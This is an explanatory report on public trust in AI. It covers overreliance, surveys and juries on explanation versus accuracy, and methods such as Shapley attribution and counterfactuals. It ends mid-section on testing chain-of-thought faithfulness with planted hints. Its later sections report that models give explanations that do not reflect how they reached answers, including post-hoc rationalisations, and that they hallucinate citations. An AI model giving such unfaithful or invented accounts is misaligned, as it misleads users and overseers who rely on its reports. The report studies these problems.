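# What makes AI systems trustworthy to the public: explanation, consistent behaviour or cited sources

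## What does it mean for the public to trust an AI system?

Researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They ask when people are willing to depend on software that predicts, recommends or writes, and whether those people have good reason to. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) traces this concern to earlier work on automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, where people rely on a machine too much, from disuse, where they neglect one that would have helped. The question is harder with AI because many current systems produce outputs in ways that neither their users nor their builders can fully follow.

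In credit scoring, for example, a bank uses a model to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. One applicant gets a low score, and a loan officer has to decide whether to accept it. The bank could give the officer a reason for the score, such as that the applicant's debts are large for their income. It could show the officer that the model's predictions were right for nine in ten past applicants with similar files, and that the same file gets the same score every time. Or it could give the officer a document to check, such as the entry in the credit file that records two missed payments.

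These grounds for trust are usually called explanation, behavioural consistency and source attribution. An explanation is an account of why the system gave an output or why the output is correct. Behavioural consistency means giving the same result when someone repeats the task, rewords it or changes its circumstances. Source attribution links an output, or each statement in it, to documents that a reader can check. Any of them can fail. When a system refuses someone a loan, the reason it gives may not be what produced the score. The system may be consistently wrong, and a good record on past applicants may not carry over to an unusual one. The missed payments it cites may be real but still be a poor reason to refuse the loan.

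### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its output could be wrong and the error would harm them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats this risk as a precondition for trust. A loan officer can trust a credit-scoring model only because a wrong score could lead to a default, and an applicant can trust it only because a wrong score could lead to a refusal, or a higher interest rate, on a loan they deserve. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the same point in her 2002 Reith Lectures: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." An officer who opens the credit file and works out the answer from it no longer needs to trust the model on that point. Cited sources therefore give people a reason to trust a system mainly when they don't open the sources, or open only one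 in twenty.

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves trust for a specific task, whether or not people actually trust it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues use the word "contract" for the particular thing a person trusts the system to do, and they illustrate it with a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Suppose this model is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another, and an explanation reveals the pattern. The explanation doesn't make the model more accurate, but it lets a user tell which outputs to accept.

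People can also arrive at the right level of trust by luck. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust "warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, an officer might trust an accurate model because its screens look professional. That trust is appropriate, but the officer would also have trusted an inaccurate model with the same screens.

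A rise in trust is good only if it is trust in the trustworthy, O'Neill (2013) argues in *What we don't understand about trust*, a talk about public institutions rather than computers. She wants people to place more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. In daily life, people judge well enough whom to trust with what. O'Neill would trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. She judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability, and says that those who want trust should supply evidence of it that other people can use.

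Competence and reliability apply fairly easily to software, but honesty is harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophical work deals mostly with trust between people, and Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, find it oddly anthropomorphic to credit a machine with benevolence or integrity. One solution is to ask for honesty from whoever describes the system. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018) builds on O'Neill in this way, calling for trustworthy claims both by a system and about it.

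Spiegelhalter's medical examples show how much those can differ. GLADYS, a program for diagnosing stomach pain, scores the evidence for and against a peptic ulcer, adding four points if food relieves the pain and subtracting eight if the history is shorter than a year. One patient ends with a score of 8, which corresponds to a 68% probability of an ulcer, and anyone can follow the sum. Finding out whether such a program does any good on a ward requires a trial. In one trial, 40 junior doctors, some of them helped by a computer program, saw more than 5,000 patients with acute abdominal pain. The program was right 64% of the time and seldom corrected a wrong first diagnosis. Yet admissions and surgery for patients with non-specific pain fell by more than 45%, which an accuracy figure would not have predicted. Spiegelhalter's explanation is that the forms and the computer encouraged the doctors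 to commit themselves to a diagnosis.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, so an observer can record it, unlike an attitude. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is not following it when it is right.

| | The person follows the output | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
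| **The system is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The system is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate refusal |

Suppose the bank's model is right about 90 of 100 applicants. An officer who accepts every score makes 90 correct decisions and overrelies on the model ten times. A colleague who accepts 85 of the 90 correct scores and overrules 8 of the 10 wrong ones makes 93 correct decisions. A bank that judged its staff only by how often they accepted the model's scores would rate the first officer higher (100 acceptances against 87), even though the colleague made more correct decisions.

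### Black boxes and language models

A black-box model is one that people cannot follow from input to output, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Secrecy is common in credit scoring. Finance companies guard their formulas to protect their competitive edge, according to the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications' *The Debate about Algorithms*, but they need to be able to explain them to regulators. Complexity is harder to overcome because disclosure does not remove it. A model may consist of billions of numbers, and a person who can read them all may still not know why it gave a particular answer.

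Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment, and the result can be fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a fluent statement or reference from a model that is false or made up. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that did not exist. A US federal court sanctioned the lawyers in that case, *Mata v. Avianca* (Biswas and Lin, 2026, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*).

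In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents relevant to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them, often with links that readers can use to check it. The answer can still misstate what a document contains.

### Who has to trust, and what they can inspect

"The public" covers people in very different positions. A user who asks a chatbot about a filing deadline can read the answer and any explanation that comes with it, and can open any sources it links to, though often there are none. In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, 31.9% of the relevant answers appealed to an outside authority such as research, reports or experts, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The records may have lost some links that users saw. A user also cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it reflects what happened inside the model. Users depend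 on the people who run the tests for information about error rates.

Loan applicants have less information to judge by, and may never learn that a model was involved. They know their own affairs, so they can spot a false entry in a credit file or a stated reason that rests on a debt they have already repaid. But they can't tell from a single refusal whether the model treats similar people alike.

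Professionals who use an AI system, such as loan officers and doctors, see many cases, can check its stated reasons against their own training, and sometimes learn how a case ended. This gives them a small, incomplete record of the system's performance. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. These professionals rely on the developer for information about the system's inner workings and wider test results.

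Regulators can demand the formula, the test data and the documentation, so in principle they can check a system's explanations, consistency and sources. They need technical experts to interpret this material. If the model is too complex to follow, even full access may not give them an explanation.

Citizens who never use an AI system can't judge it by its output. Knowles and Richards argue that the public is usually in a similar position, because people are subject to AI rather than users of it and encounter too many systems, often without noticing, to judge each one. Such people can only trust the arrangements around AI: rules, outside audits of documentation, and visible penalties for companies that break the rules. Knowles and Richards conclude that public distrust has little to do with people's inability to understand how AI works, and that better regulation would reduce it more than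 better explanations would.

This is persuasive up to a point, but external review will not promote trust if people distrust the reviewers, as *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* points out. An audit may also fail to produce anything an outsider can use, a complaint O'Neill made about many systems of accountability in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* Her example was the informed-consent form, which protects the hospital once the patient has signed it, even if the patient could not understand it. Technical documentation for AI could easily have the same problem. Spiegelhalter's remedy is to publish in layers. Predict, a tool that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery, offers a verbal summary, then graphs, then text and tables on the methods, then the mathematics, then the code, so that patients can stop early while specialists read on.

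### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires and tests, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both change when experimenters make a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short form predict whether people intend to rely on the system. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 Americans to rate search results on whether they seemed accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. They also asked whether participants would share a result with a friend, and recorded clicks and time spent.

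Other researchers look at what people do. Many experiments count how often participants agree with a system's advice or switch to it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a game with real money, in which participants chose how many of 100 points to send to an AI system. The system received triple that number and could return any amount. Biswas and Lin studied checking in ordinary use and found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 exchanges where a chatbot had offered a checkable claim or recommendation. That figure leaves out anyone who looked the answer up elsewhere, and it does not show whether the checking caught any errors.

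These measures can give different results. Li and Aral found that trust ratings closely matched willingness to share on every topic except taxes and inflation, where people trusted the information more than they were willing to share it. Clicks are harder to interpret. Among people who saw AI results, those who trusted them more clicked more. But on average, participants trusted ordinary search results more than AI results with identical content, yet clicked on the ordinary results less.

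The widest gap is between what people say about AI and how they use it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but relied on it anyway, because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but an experiment with 407 people also suggests that trust and reliance can differ. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked participants to approve or reject a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended, then had a chatbot argue against the experts. Most of those who had approved the budget changed their minds. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the chatbot more but did not trust it more. The scenario was fictional and had no correct answer, so the experiment shows reliance but cannot show whether it was overreliance. Ibrahim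 and colleagues list some motives that can make people's use of AI differ from their attitudes towards it, such as saving time and reducing workload.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), however, the correlation between reported trust and the rate at which people accepted AI advice ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across tasks, and the correlation with overreliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. The calculation pools all interactions at each level of trust, which smooths out individual differences and tends to make correlations look stronger than they would be person by person. Trust ratings still clearly carry some information about behaviour, but they don't show whether the behaviour was right, since a trusting person may accept good and bad advice alike.

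Agreement rates have the same defect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance directly and found no settled method. Ten used the scheme in the table above, which can count agreement as reliance. If the model recommends refusing an applicant whom the officer would have refused anyway, the officer has agreed with the model without relying on it. Another ten experiments therefore recorded the person's decision before and after the advice and looked at cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right kept their decision despite wrong advice. The remaining two experiments assessed whether the model's influence on the decision was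 beneficial or harmful.

Even the better measures are limited. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, and most of the metrics are designed for advice that is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects. They are harder to apply to a chatbot's answer, which may be right in four sentences and wrong in the fifth.

Citizens who never use an AI system make no decisions with it that researchers could score, so researchers survey them instead. O'Neill's 2009 lecture describes the limits of such surveys. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. These figures record attitudes to whole professions, so they would not help a patient decide which doctor to believe.

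## What do people say they want from AI systems that affect them?

Most people say they want to understand how an AI system that affects them reaches its decisions, but they are less willing to accept more errors in exchange. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies that asked 2,475 people in the US and the UK about both. The researchers called an AI "explainable" if someone could put its decisions into non-technical terms. This is close to interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs.

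### When explanation is free

In the first study, 170 Americans each read about 20 real uses of AI and rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for the AI to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half of the participants read about systems that advise a person and half about systems that decide on a person's behalf, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. If that carries over to lending, applicants would want an explainable score whether the model advises a loan officer or makes the decision itself.

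Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave similar answers when the researchers replaced "explainable" with "understandable". Their average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68, where 3 meant "moderately important". Both groups rated high-stakes uses about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones, and uses that ration something scarce about 0.6 points higher than those that don't. But high-stakes uses such as parole differ from low-stakes ones such as picture-sorting in many other ways, and nearly every use that rationed something also had high stakes. A further study with 84 people therefore varied only the stakes and the scarcity within each task, such as allocating vaccines or choosing which standby passengers board a flight. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49.

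People seem to want explanations from accurate models almost as much as from poor ones. To test whether accuracy matters, Nussberger and colleagues asked 261 Americans to rate how important an explanation was for each of four models, shown side by side, with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.72. However, participants didn't have to give anything up to rate an explanation highly, and people can call several things very important at once.

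### When explanation costs accuracy

The last two studies asked participants to weigh accuracy against explainability. Participants read that an AI would ideally be both accurate and explainable, but that in practice more of one often means less of the other, a premise that some researchers dispute. They then moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". The midpoint counted as zero, with positive scores towards the explainable end and negative scores towards the accurate end.

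People slightly preferred accuracy to explanation. On a scale where negative scores favour accuracy and zero is the midpoint, the average was −0.36 among 112 Americans and −0.32 in a representative US sample of 1,344. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the averages were only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and a good many answers must have favoured explanation.

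In the larger study, each participant saw only one combination of stakes and supply, for example a mild or a deadly flu with plenty of vaccine or very little. High stakes moved the average a further 0.28 towards accuracy and scarcity moved it 0.15, effects that Nussberger and colleagues describe as extremely small. The same conditions had also made people rate explanation as more important. These results are compatible because when more depends on a decision, people want more explanation and more accuracy, and a wrong decision also does them more harm.

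Nussberger and colleagues told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer "mistakes", and they concede that the word may have made accuracy sound more attractive. One end of the slider was also never a serious option, because nobody has much use for a system that is "not at all accurate", however well someone can explain it. Participants also didn't know how much accuracy they would give up for a given amount of explanation. A bank choosing between a readable model that is right 90% of the time and an unreadable one that is right 92% of the time faces a much narrower choice than the slider offered. None of the five cases came from criminal justice, although parole had scored highest when explanation didn't require giving up accuracy.

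The researchers worry about this preference for accuracy. They use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" to describe answers that people use without understanding them. A drug that works for unknown reasons may become dangerous when combined with another drug, and so may a diagnostic system when combined with a system that rations treatment. People can also use opacity as an excuse. When a Covid-19 vaccine scheme put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers, the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

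### What two citizens' juries decided

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, whose members spent five days in February 2019 weighing the accuracy of AI decisions against their explainability. Each jury had 18 members, whom the organisers chose to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four cases in small groups and voted in secret.

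In every case they could choose between three systems. System A was an expert system, a program that follows written rules. It was less accurate than a human expert, but someone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It was as accurate as a human expert, and people could find out which factors mattered but not how they mattered. System C used deep learning. It was more accurate than a human expert but came with no explanation.

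| Case | A: full explanation, below expert accuracy | B: partial explanation, expert accuracy | C: no explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice (risk of reoffending) | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, the jurors thought mainly about lives saved and kidneys wasted. They thought it mattered more for patients to know that they had a match than to know why. One group in Coventry wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Jurors had also heard that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Some considered the accurate system fairer because it would give patients more equal access to treatment.

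For jobs, by contrast, a small gain in accuracy seemed worth little to the jurors because there is rarely one best person for a post, whereas a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. The criminal justice case divided them most. Many doubted that software could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend, and they expected the data to contain old biases that only an explanation would reveal. They also thought an explanation would give the offender something to work on and the police something to discuss. Even so, eight jurors chose System C, and some argued that it would protect the public better or remove individual officers' prejudices.

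The jurors seem to have valued explanations for their usefulness to the person receiving them. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve a CV or contest the decision, but a patient can do much less with an explanation of why a kidney matched. This reasoning fits lending better than medicine, since a loan applicant can also dispute a mistaken reason.

The juries were small and disagreed on recruitment. Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. This difference in witnesses could have widened or narrowed the contrast between the domains. The organisers also set the accuracy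 levels to make the choices clear, not to match real systems.

Doctors may want explanations more than their patients do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though the physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for it. They may want explanations because they have to answer for their decisions and may have to justify them to patients.

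### Choice experiments in medicine

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between imaginary options that vary in several features, and the researchers calculate how much each feature affects the choice. This avoids a weakness of rating scales, which let people rate every feature as important. But the method can only rank the features that the researchers vary.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a worrying rash photographed in a booth and given a first diagnosis by an AI. Each person then chose between two versions of the visit, six times. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. Against the same baseline, an AI as good as a specialist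 added 24.8 points, and one as good as a general practitioner added 19.1. Having a clinician present added 18.4 points. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, added 11.1, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group. Certification by the local hospital added 7.8.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 340 US patients compared pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. They chose which device they would trust more and, separately, which they would rather use. Regulatory approval raised trust the most (19.3 points), followed by high accuracy (16.6), a doctor's oversight (15.5) and evidence that the device improved on usual care (14.1). A doctor's oversight had the largest effect on which device people would use (17.9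 points), while approval ranked fourth (13.3). The participants were volunteers from a research registry, and 78% of those who gave their education had at least a bachelor's degree, so the exact order may not hold for the wider public.

Some of the most informative evidence of trustworthiness had little effect in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues found that external validation, meaning tests outside the setting where the device was developed, added only 2.8 points to trust. A promise to look for faults before they cause trouble added nothing measurable. Bracic and colleagues point out that local review can show whether a system works in the patient's own hospital, yet their respondents gave it less weight than the two national endorsements. Respondents also did not prefer an AI whose makers disclosed nothing about its training data to one trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy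 people. Patients can't easily judge a validation study, so it is reasonable for them to look for the name of a body that can, but this works only if that body has done its job.

Neither team varied explanation or source attribution, so their results can't show where these would rank. The same is true of *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025), an Australian experiment whose six features included accuracy, privacy and the waiting time for results, but not explanation.

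Two other experiments did include explanation. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, offered 1,027 Danish adults hospital systems whose decisions were as explainable as a physician's, less explainable or not explainable at all. Whether a physician kept final responsibility mattered most, accounting for 46.8% of the total weight in participants' choices. Explanation accounted for 27.3%, tests for discrimination 14.8% and performance 6.6%. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the experiment with 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility again came first, with 31.5%, followed by explanation with 27.7%, and performance had about 9%.

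| Experiment | Participants | Worst AI performance on offer | Explanation varied? | Sources varied? | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracic and colleagues | 3,000 US adults | Worse than a general practitioner | No | No | Performance |
| Zhu and colleagues | 340 US patients | "Low" accuracy | No | No | Approval (for trust), a doctor's oversight (for use) |
| Ploug and colleagues | 1,027 Danish adults | As good as a physician | Yes | No | A physician's responsibility, then explanation |
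| Toh and colleagues | 596 people in Singapore | As good as a doctor | Yes | No | A doctor's responsibility, then explanation |

Performance came first in the American rash experiment and fourth in the Danish one, largely because of the options each experiment offered. A feature's weight depends on how much its best and worst versions differ. Ploug and colleagues never offered a system that was worse than a physician, since they thought no hospital would introduce one, and they acknowledge that this probably lowered the weight of performance. The reduction may have been large, since 19.1 of the 32.5 points for performance in the American experiment came from the step up to the level of a general practitioner. Without that step, performance would be worth 13.4 points, less than the presence of a clinician.

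This doesn't explain the juries' choices. Systems B and C were both at least as accurate as an expert, yet jurors in the stroke case chose C over B by 31 votes to 5. The jurors had five days to consider what extra accuracy meant for patients, while the Danish respondents compared phrases such as "somewhat better". System B also gave only a partial explanation, and jurors had no option that was both as accurate as an expert and fully explained. These results suggest that people want medical AI to be at least as good as the professional it assists or replaces, but disagree about how much explanation they would give up for better performance than that.

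Other evidence from medicine is just as mixed. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 situations they covered, but that count includes experiments in which the options did not differ in explanation. In *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026), Haggenmüller and colleagues surveyed dermatology patients and found that explainability (26.6%) outweighed diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). In the same survey, 41.6% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions.

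The four experiments in the table understandably don't include sources, since a program that classifies a photograph of a rash has no document to cite. They therefore offer no guidance on chatbots that answer medical questions, where a patient could open a link and read the guideline behind the advice.

### Polls and interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the chatbot Claude, invited its users to an open-ended interview about their hopes and fears for AI. A version of Claude asked the questions, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Unreliability included hallucinations, fake citations and the work of checking answers. People could raise several worries, and raised 2.3 on average.

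In a separate count of anything people said about AI and decisions during the interview, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions and 22% described AI as a help. Of those who complained about unreliability, 79% had experienced or seen it themselves. Difficulty in understanding how AI works is not among the 13 main categories of concern. Nobody asked users about this directly, so they may still care about it, but errors and invented references evidently come to mind more readily.

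The respondents had chosen to use Claude and kept using it. The interviewer also asked about their hopes first and then about developments that would go against those hopes, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. The percentages describe what keen users talk about and are a poor guide to the general public's views.

The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026), which commissioned the survey, found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Trust in governments and international bodies was little higher, at 19% or 20%, while 43% trusted independent experts. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three answers. This fits the argument of Knowles and Richards that people who can't inspect AI systems have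 to trust the rules and institutions around them.

The 15% figure is about who should be in charge, not whether an answer is correct. Someone may distrust a company's judgement on AI policy and still follow its chatbot's recipe or tax advice. Three in four respondents also said that AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks where they rated it most capable. The sample is large and weighted to match the population, but it covers one country at one time, and the sponsor sells AI.

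*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) reports a survey of about 13,500 patients in several countries, run by researchers with no AI product to sell. Of these patients, 43.6% trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis, and 48.5% were confident that it would improve health care. Among the 211 who called themselves experts on AI, 77.3% were confident that it would improve health care. Knowledge of AI may increase confidence in it, or enthusiasts may be more likely to call themselves experts.

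### What people say and what they do

All of these people were describing what they would want rather than acting on it. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that choice experiments have correctly predicted more than 93% of people's choices, but such predictions assume that people see the same information in real life as in the experiment. Bracic and colleagues note that patients rarely learn how well a medical AI performs, who has checked it or what data its makers used. A patient who cares most about accuracy can't act on that preference without being told how accurate the system is.

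Trust can also fall without much effect on what people intend to do. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine eye examinations in which a doctor used AI. Participants trusted the medical decision less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features in the images (5.00 against 5.37 on a seven-point scale). Their stated willingness to follow the doctor's advice was 5.42 against 5.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 570 people gave similar results.

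Lawyers in the Anthropic interviews describe a similar split in their own work. Nearly half described first-hand trouble with unreliable AI, but as a group they reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions. Bad experiences had evidently not stopped them from using it.

Nussberger and colleagues cite one case in which people acted against the preference for accuracy that the paper's own participants expressed. People who found a joke-recommending AI opaque avoided relying on it, although they knew it was more accurate than human recommenders. However, little is at stake in a bad joke, and in the slider studies the preference for accuracy was weaker when the stakes were low.

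## What kinds of explanation can an AI system give, and are they accurate?

Most of these surveys asked about explanation in general, but an applicant refused a loan could receive several quite different kinds. The bank might use a model simple enough for the applicant to read. It might report how much each fact in the file raised or lowered the score, or name a change that would have led to approval. A language model might write out reasons in ordinary sentences. Researchers might also study the model's internal computations, as some now do with large language models.

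An AI system can explain why its answer is correct without describing how it produced that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One group of internal computations approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which shows why 95 is correct but isn't the method it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

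Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates it from validity, which is whether the reasoning holds up. Someone checking a sum needs only a valid explanation, because a sound proof confirms the answer however the system reached it. An applicant who suspects that a bank's model marks down their neighbourhood needs a faithful explanation, because the bank may be able to give sound reasons for the refusal even if the postcode is what lowered the score.

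### Models simple enough to read

A readable model combines a few facts by rules that a person can follow. Suppose a bank starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 20 for an income above €40,000, subtracts 15 for each missed payment in the past year and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant who earns more than €40,000 but has missed one payment ends with 55 points and gets no loan. GLADYS, the points system for diagnosing ulcers, works the same way. Short decision trees, in which a series of yes-or-no questions leads to a result, are readable too.

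The rules are the explanation here, so it is faithful by design. If the bank publishes them, applicants, loan officers and regulators can redo the sum, and the applicant can see that a clean record would have brought 70 points. The published rules don't show why a missed payment takes off 15 points rather than 10, which depends on how past borrowers behaved, or whether the points predict repayment. Larger models are also harder to read. A person can follow one path through a decision tree with 5,000 branches but can't keep the whole tree in mind. Some researchers want high-stakes decisions to use only readable models, which would rule out every large language model for those decisions.

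### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a share of the credit or blame for an output. It is useful when nobody can interpret the model's inner workings. To explain a loan score, for example, the software takes the model, one applicant's file and a set of other applicants for comparison, and returns a positive or negative number for each fact in the file. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, as practical approximations of an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds; in a loan score, the players are the facts in the file.

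Suppose a model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. Without any facts about the applicant, it gives 0.50, the average for all applicants. It gives 0.70 with only the applicant's income, 0.40 with only their debt, and 0.45 with both. The effect of income depends on whether the debt is already known, so Shapley's method calculates the effect for every order in which the facts can be added and takes the average.

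| Order in which the model gets the facts | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 |
| Debt, then income | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.125 | −0.175 |

The two averages add up to −0.05, the difference between the starting score of 0.50 and the final score of 0.45. If the two facts had acted separately, the score would have been 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.60. The real score is 0.15 lower because the model also penalises this combination of income and debt. Shapley's method splits that penalty equally, subtracting 0.075 from each fact's contribution, so an applicant who sees only the averages can't tell that the combination lowered the score.

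The applicant also can't tell from these numbers what to do or what score the bank requires. A contribution of −0.175 compares their debt with not knowing the debt, so it doesn't predict what would happen if they paid off half of it. Contributions add up whether the model is good or bad, and they don't show whether the debt figure in the file is correct, whether people with such debts repay less often, or whether the bank should be using the figure.

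The calculation is harder with real files. An exact answer requires the model's score for every combination of known and unknown facts. Two facts require four scores, but twenty require more than a million, so the tools usually estimate. Most models also can't run with a fact missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants. A different comparison group can therefore produce different contributions, even for the same model and file. Developers and loan officers who know the model and its usual inputs can allow for this, for example when they check whether a model relies heavily on something it should ignore, but most applicants can't.

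### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, for example "with debts of €9,000 instead of €14,000, you would have been approved". To find one, software runs altered versions of the applicant's file through the model and looks for the smallest change that brings the score above the bank's threshold. The software doesn't need access to the model's internal workings, so a bank can give such explanations without publishing its formula. They suit the applicant better than a list of contributions, and they come closest to what the jurors in Manchester and Coventry wanted for rejected job applicants.

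Anyone who can run the model can check the statement by entering €9,000. But a true counterfactual may leave out the fact that matters most to the applicant. Many different changes would usually have led to approval, such as a higher income, more time in the same job or a different postcode, and somebody has to decide which to report. Which change is "smallest" depends on whether €1,000 less debt counts as a bigger or smaller change than €1,000 more income. The bank also has to leave out changes that nobody can make, such as being five years older. A bank that wanted to conceal the role of the postcode could always report the debt instead, without telling the applicant anything false.

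A counterfactual describes a past decision, so acting on it doesn't guarantee a different result next time. By the time the applicant has paid off €5,000, the bank may have a new model, or the repayments may have used up savings that also counted towards the score.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write reasons for an answer in ordinary prose. It works from the question, and often from the answer too, when a user asks for reasons afterwards. Anyone who can read the answer can read the reasons, so this is the kind of explanation most people see. Newer "reasoning models" also write at length before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text can be part of the computation, since each fragment the model writes becomes input for the next.

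A model's written reasoning may also play no part in producing its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model constructs afterwards to justify a predetermined answer from steps that read smoothly but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Earlier work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that models often continue writing long after they have settled on an answer.

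#### Testing with planted hints

Researchers have no independent record of a model's actual reasoning to compare with its written explanation. Instead, they can change something that affects the answer and check whether the explanation reflects the change. They can also cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part they edited.

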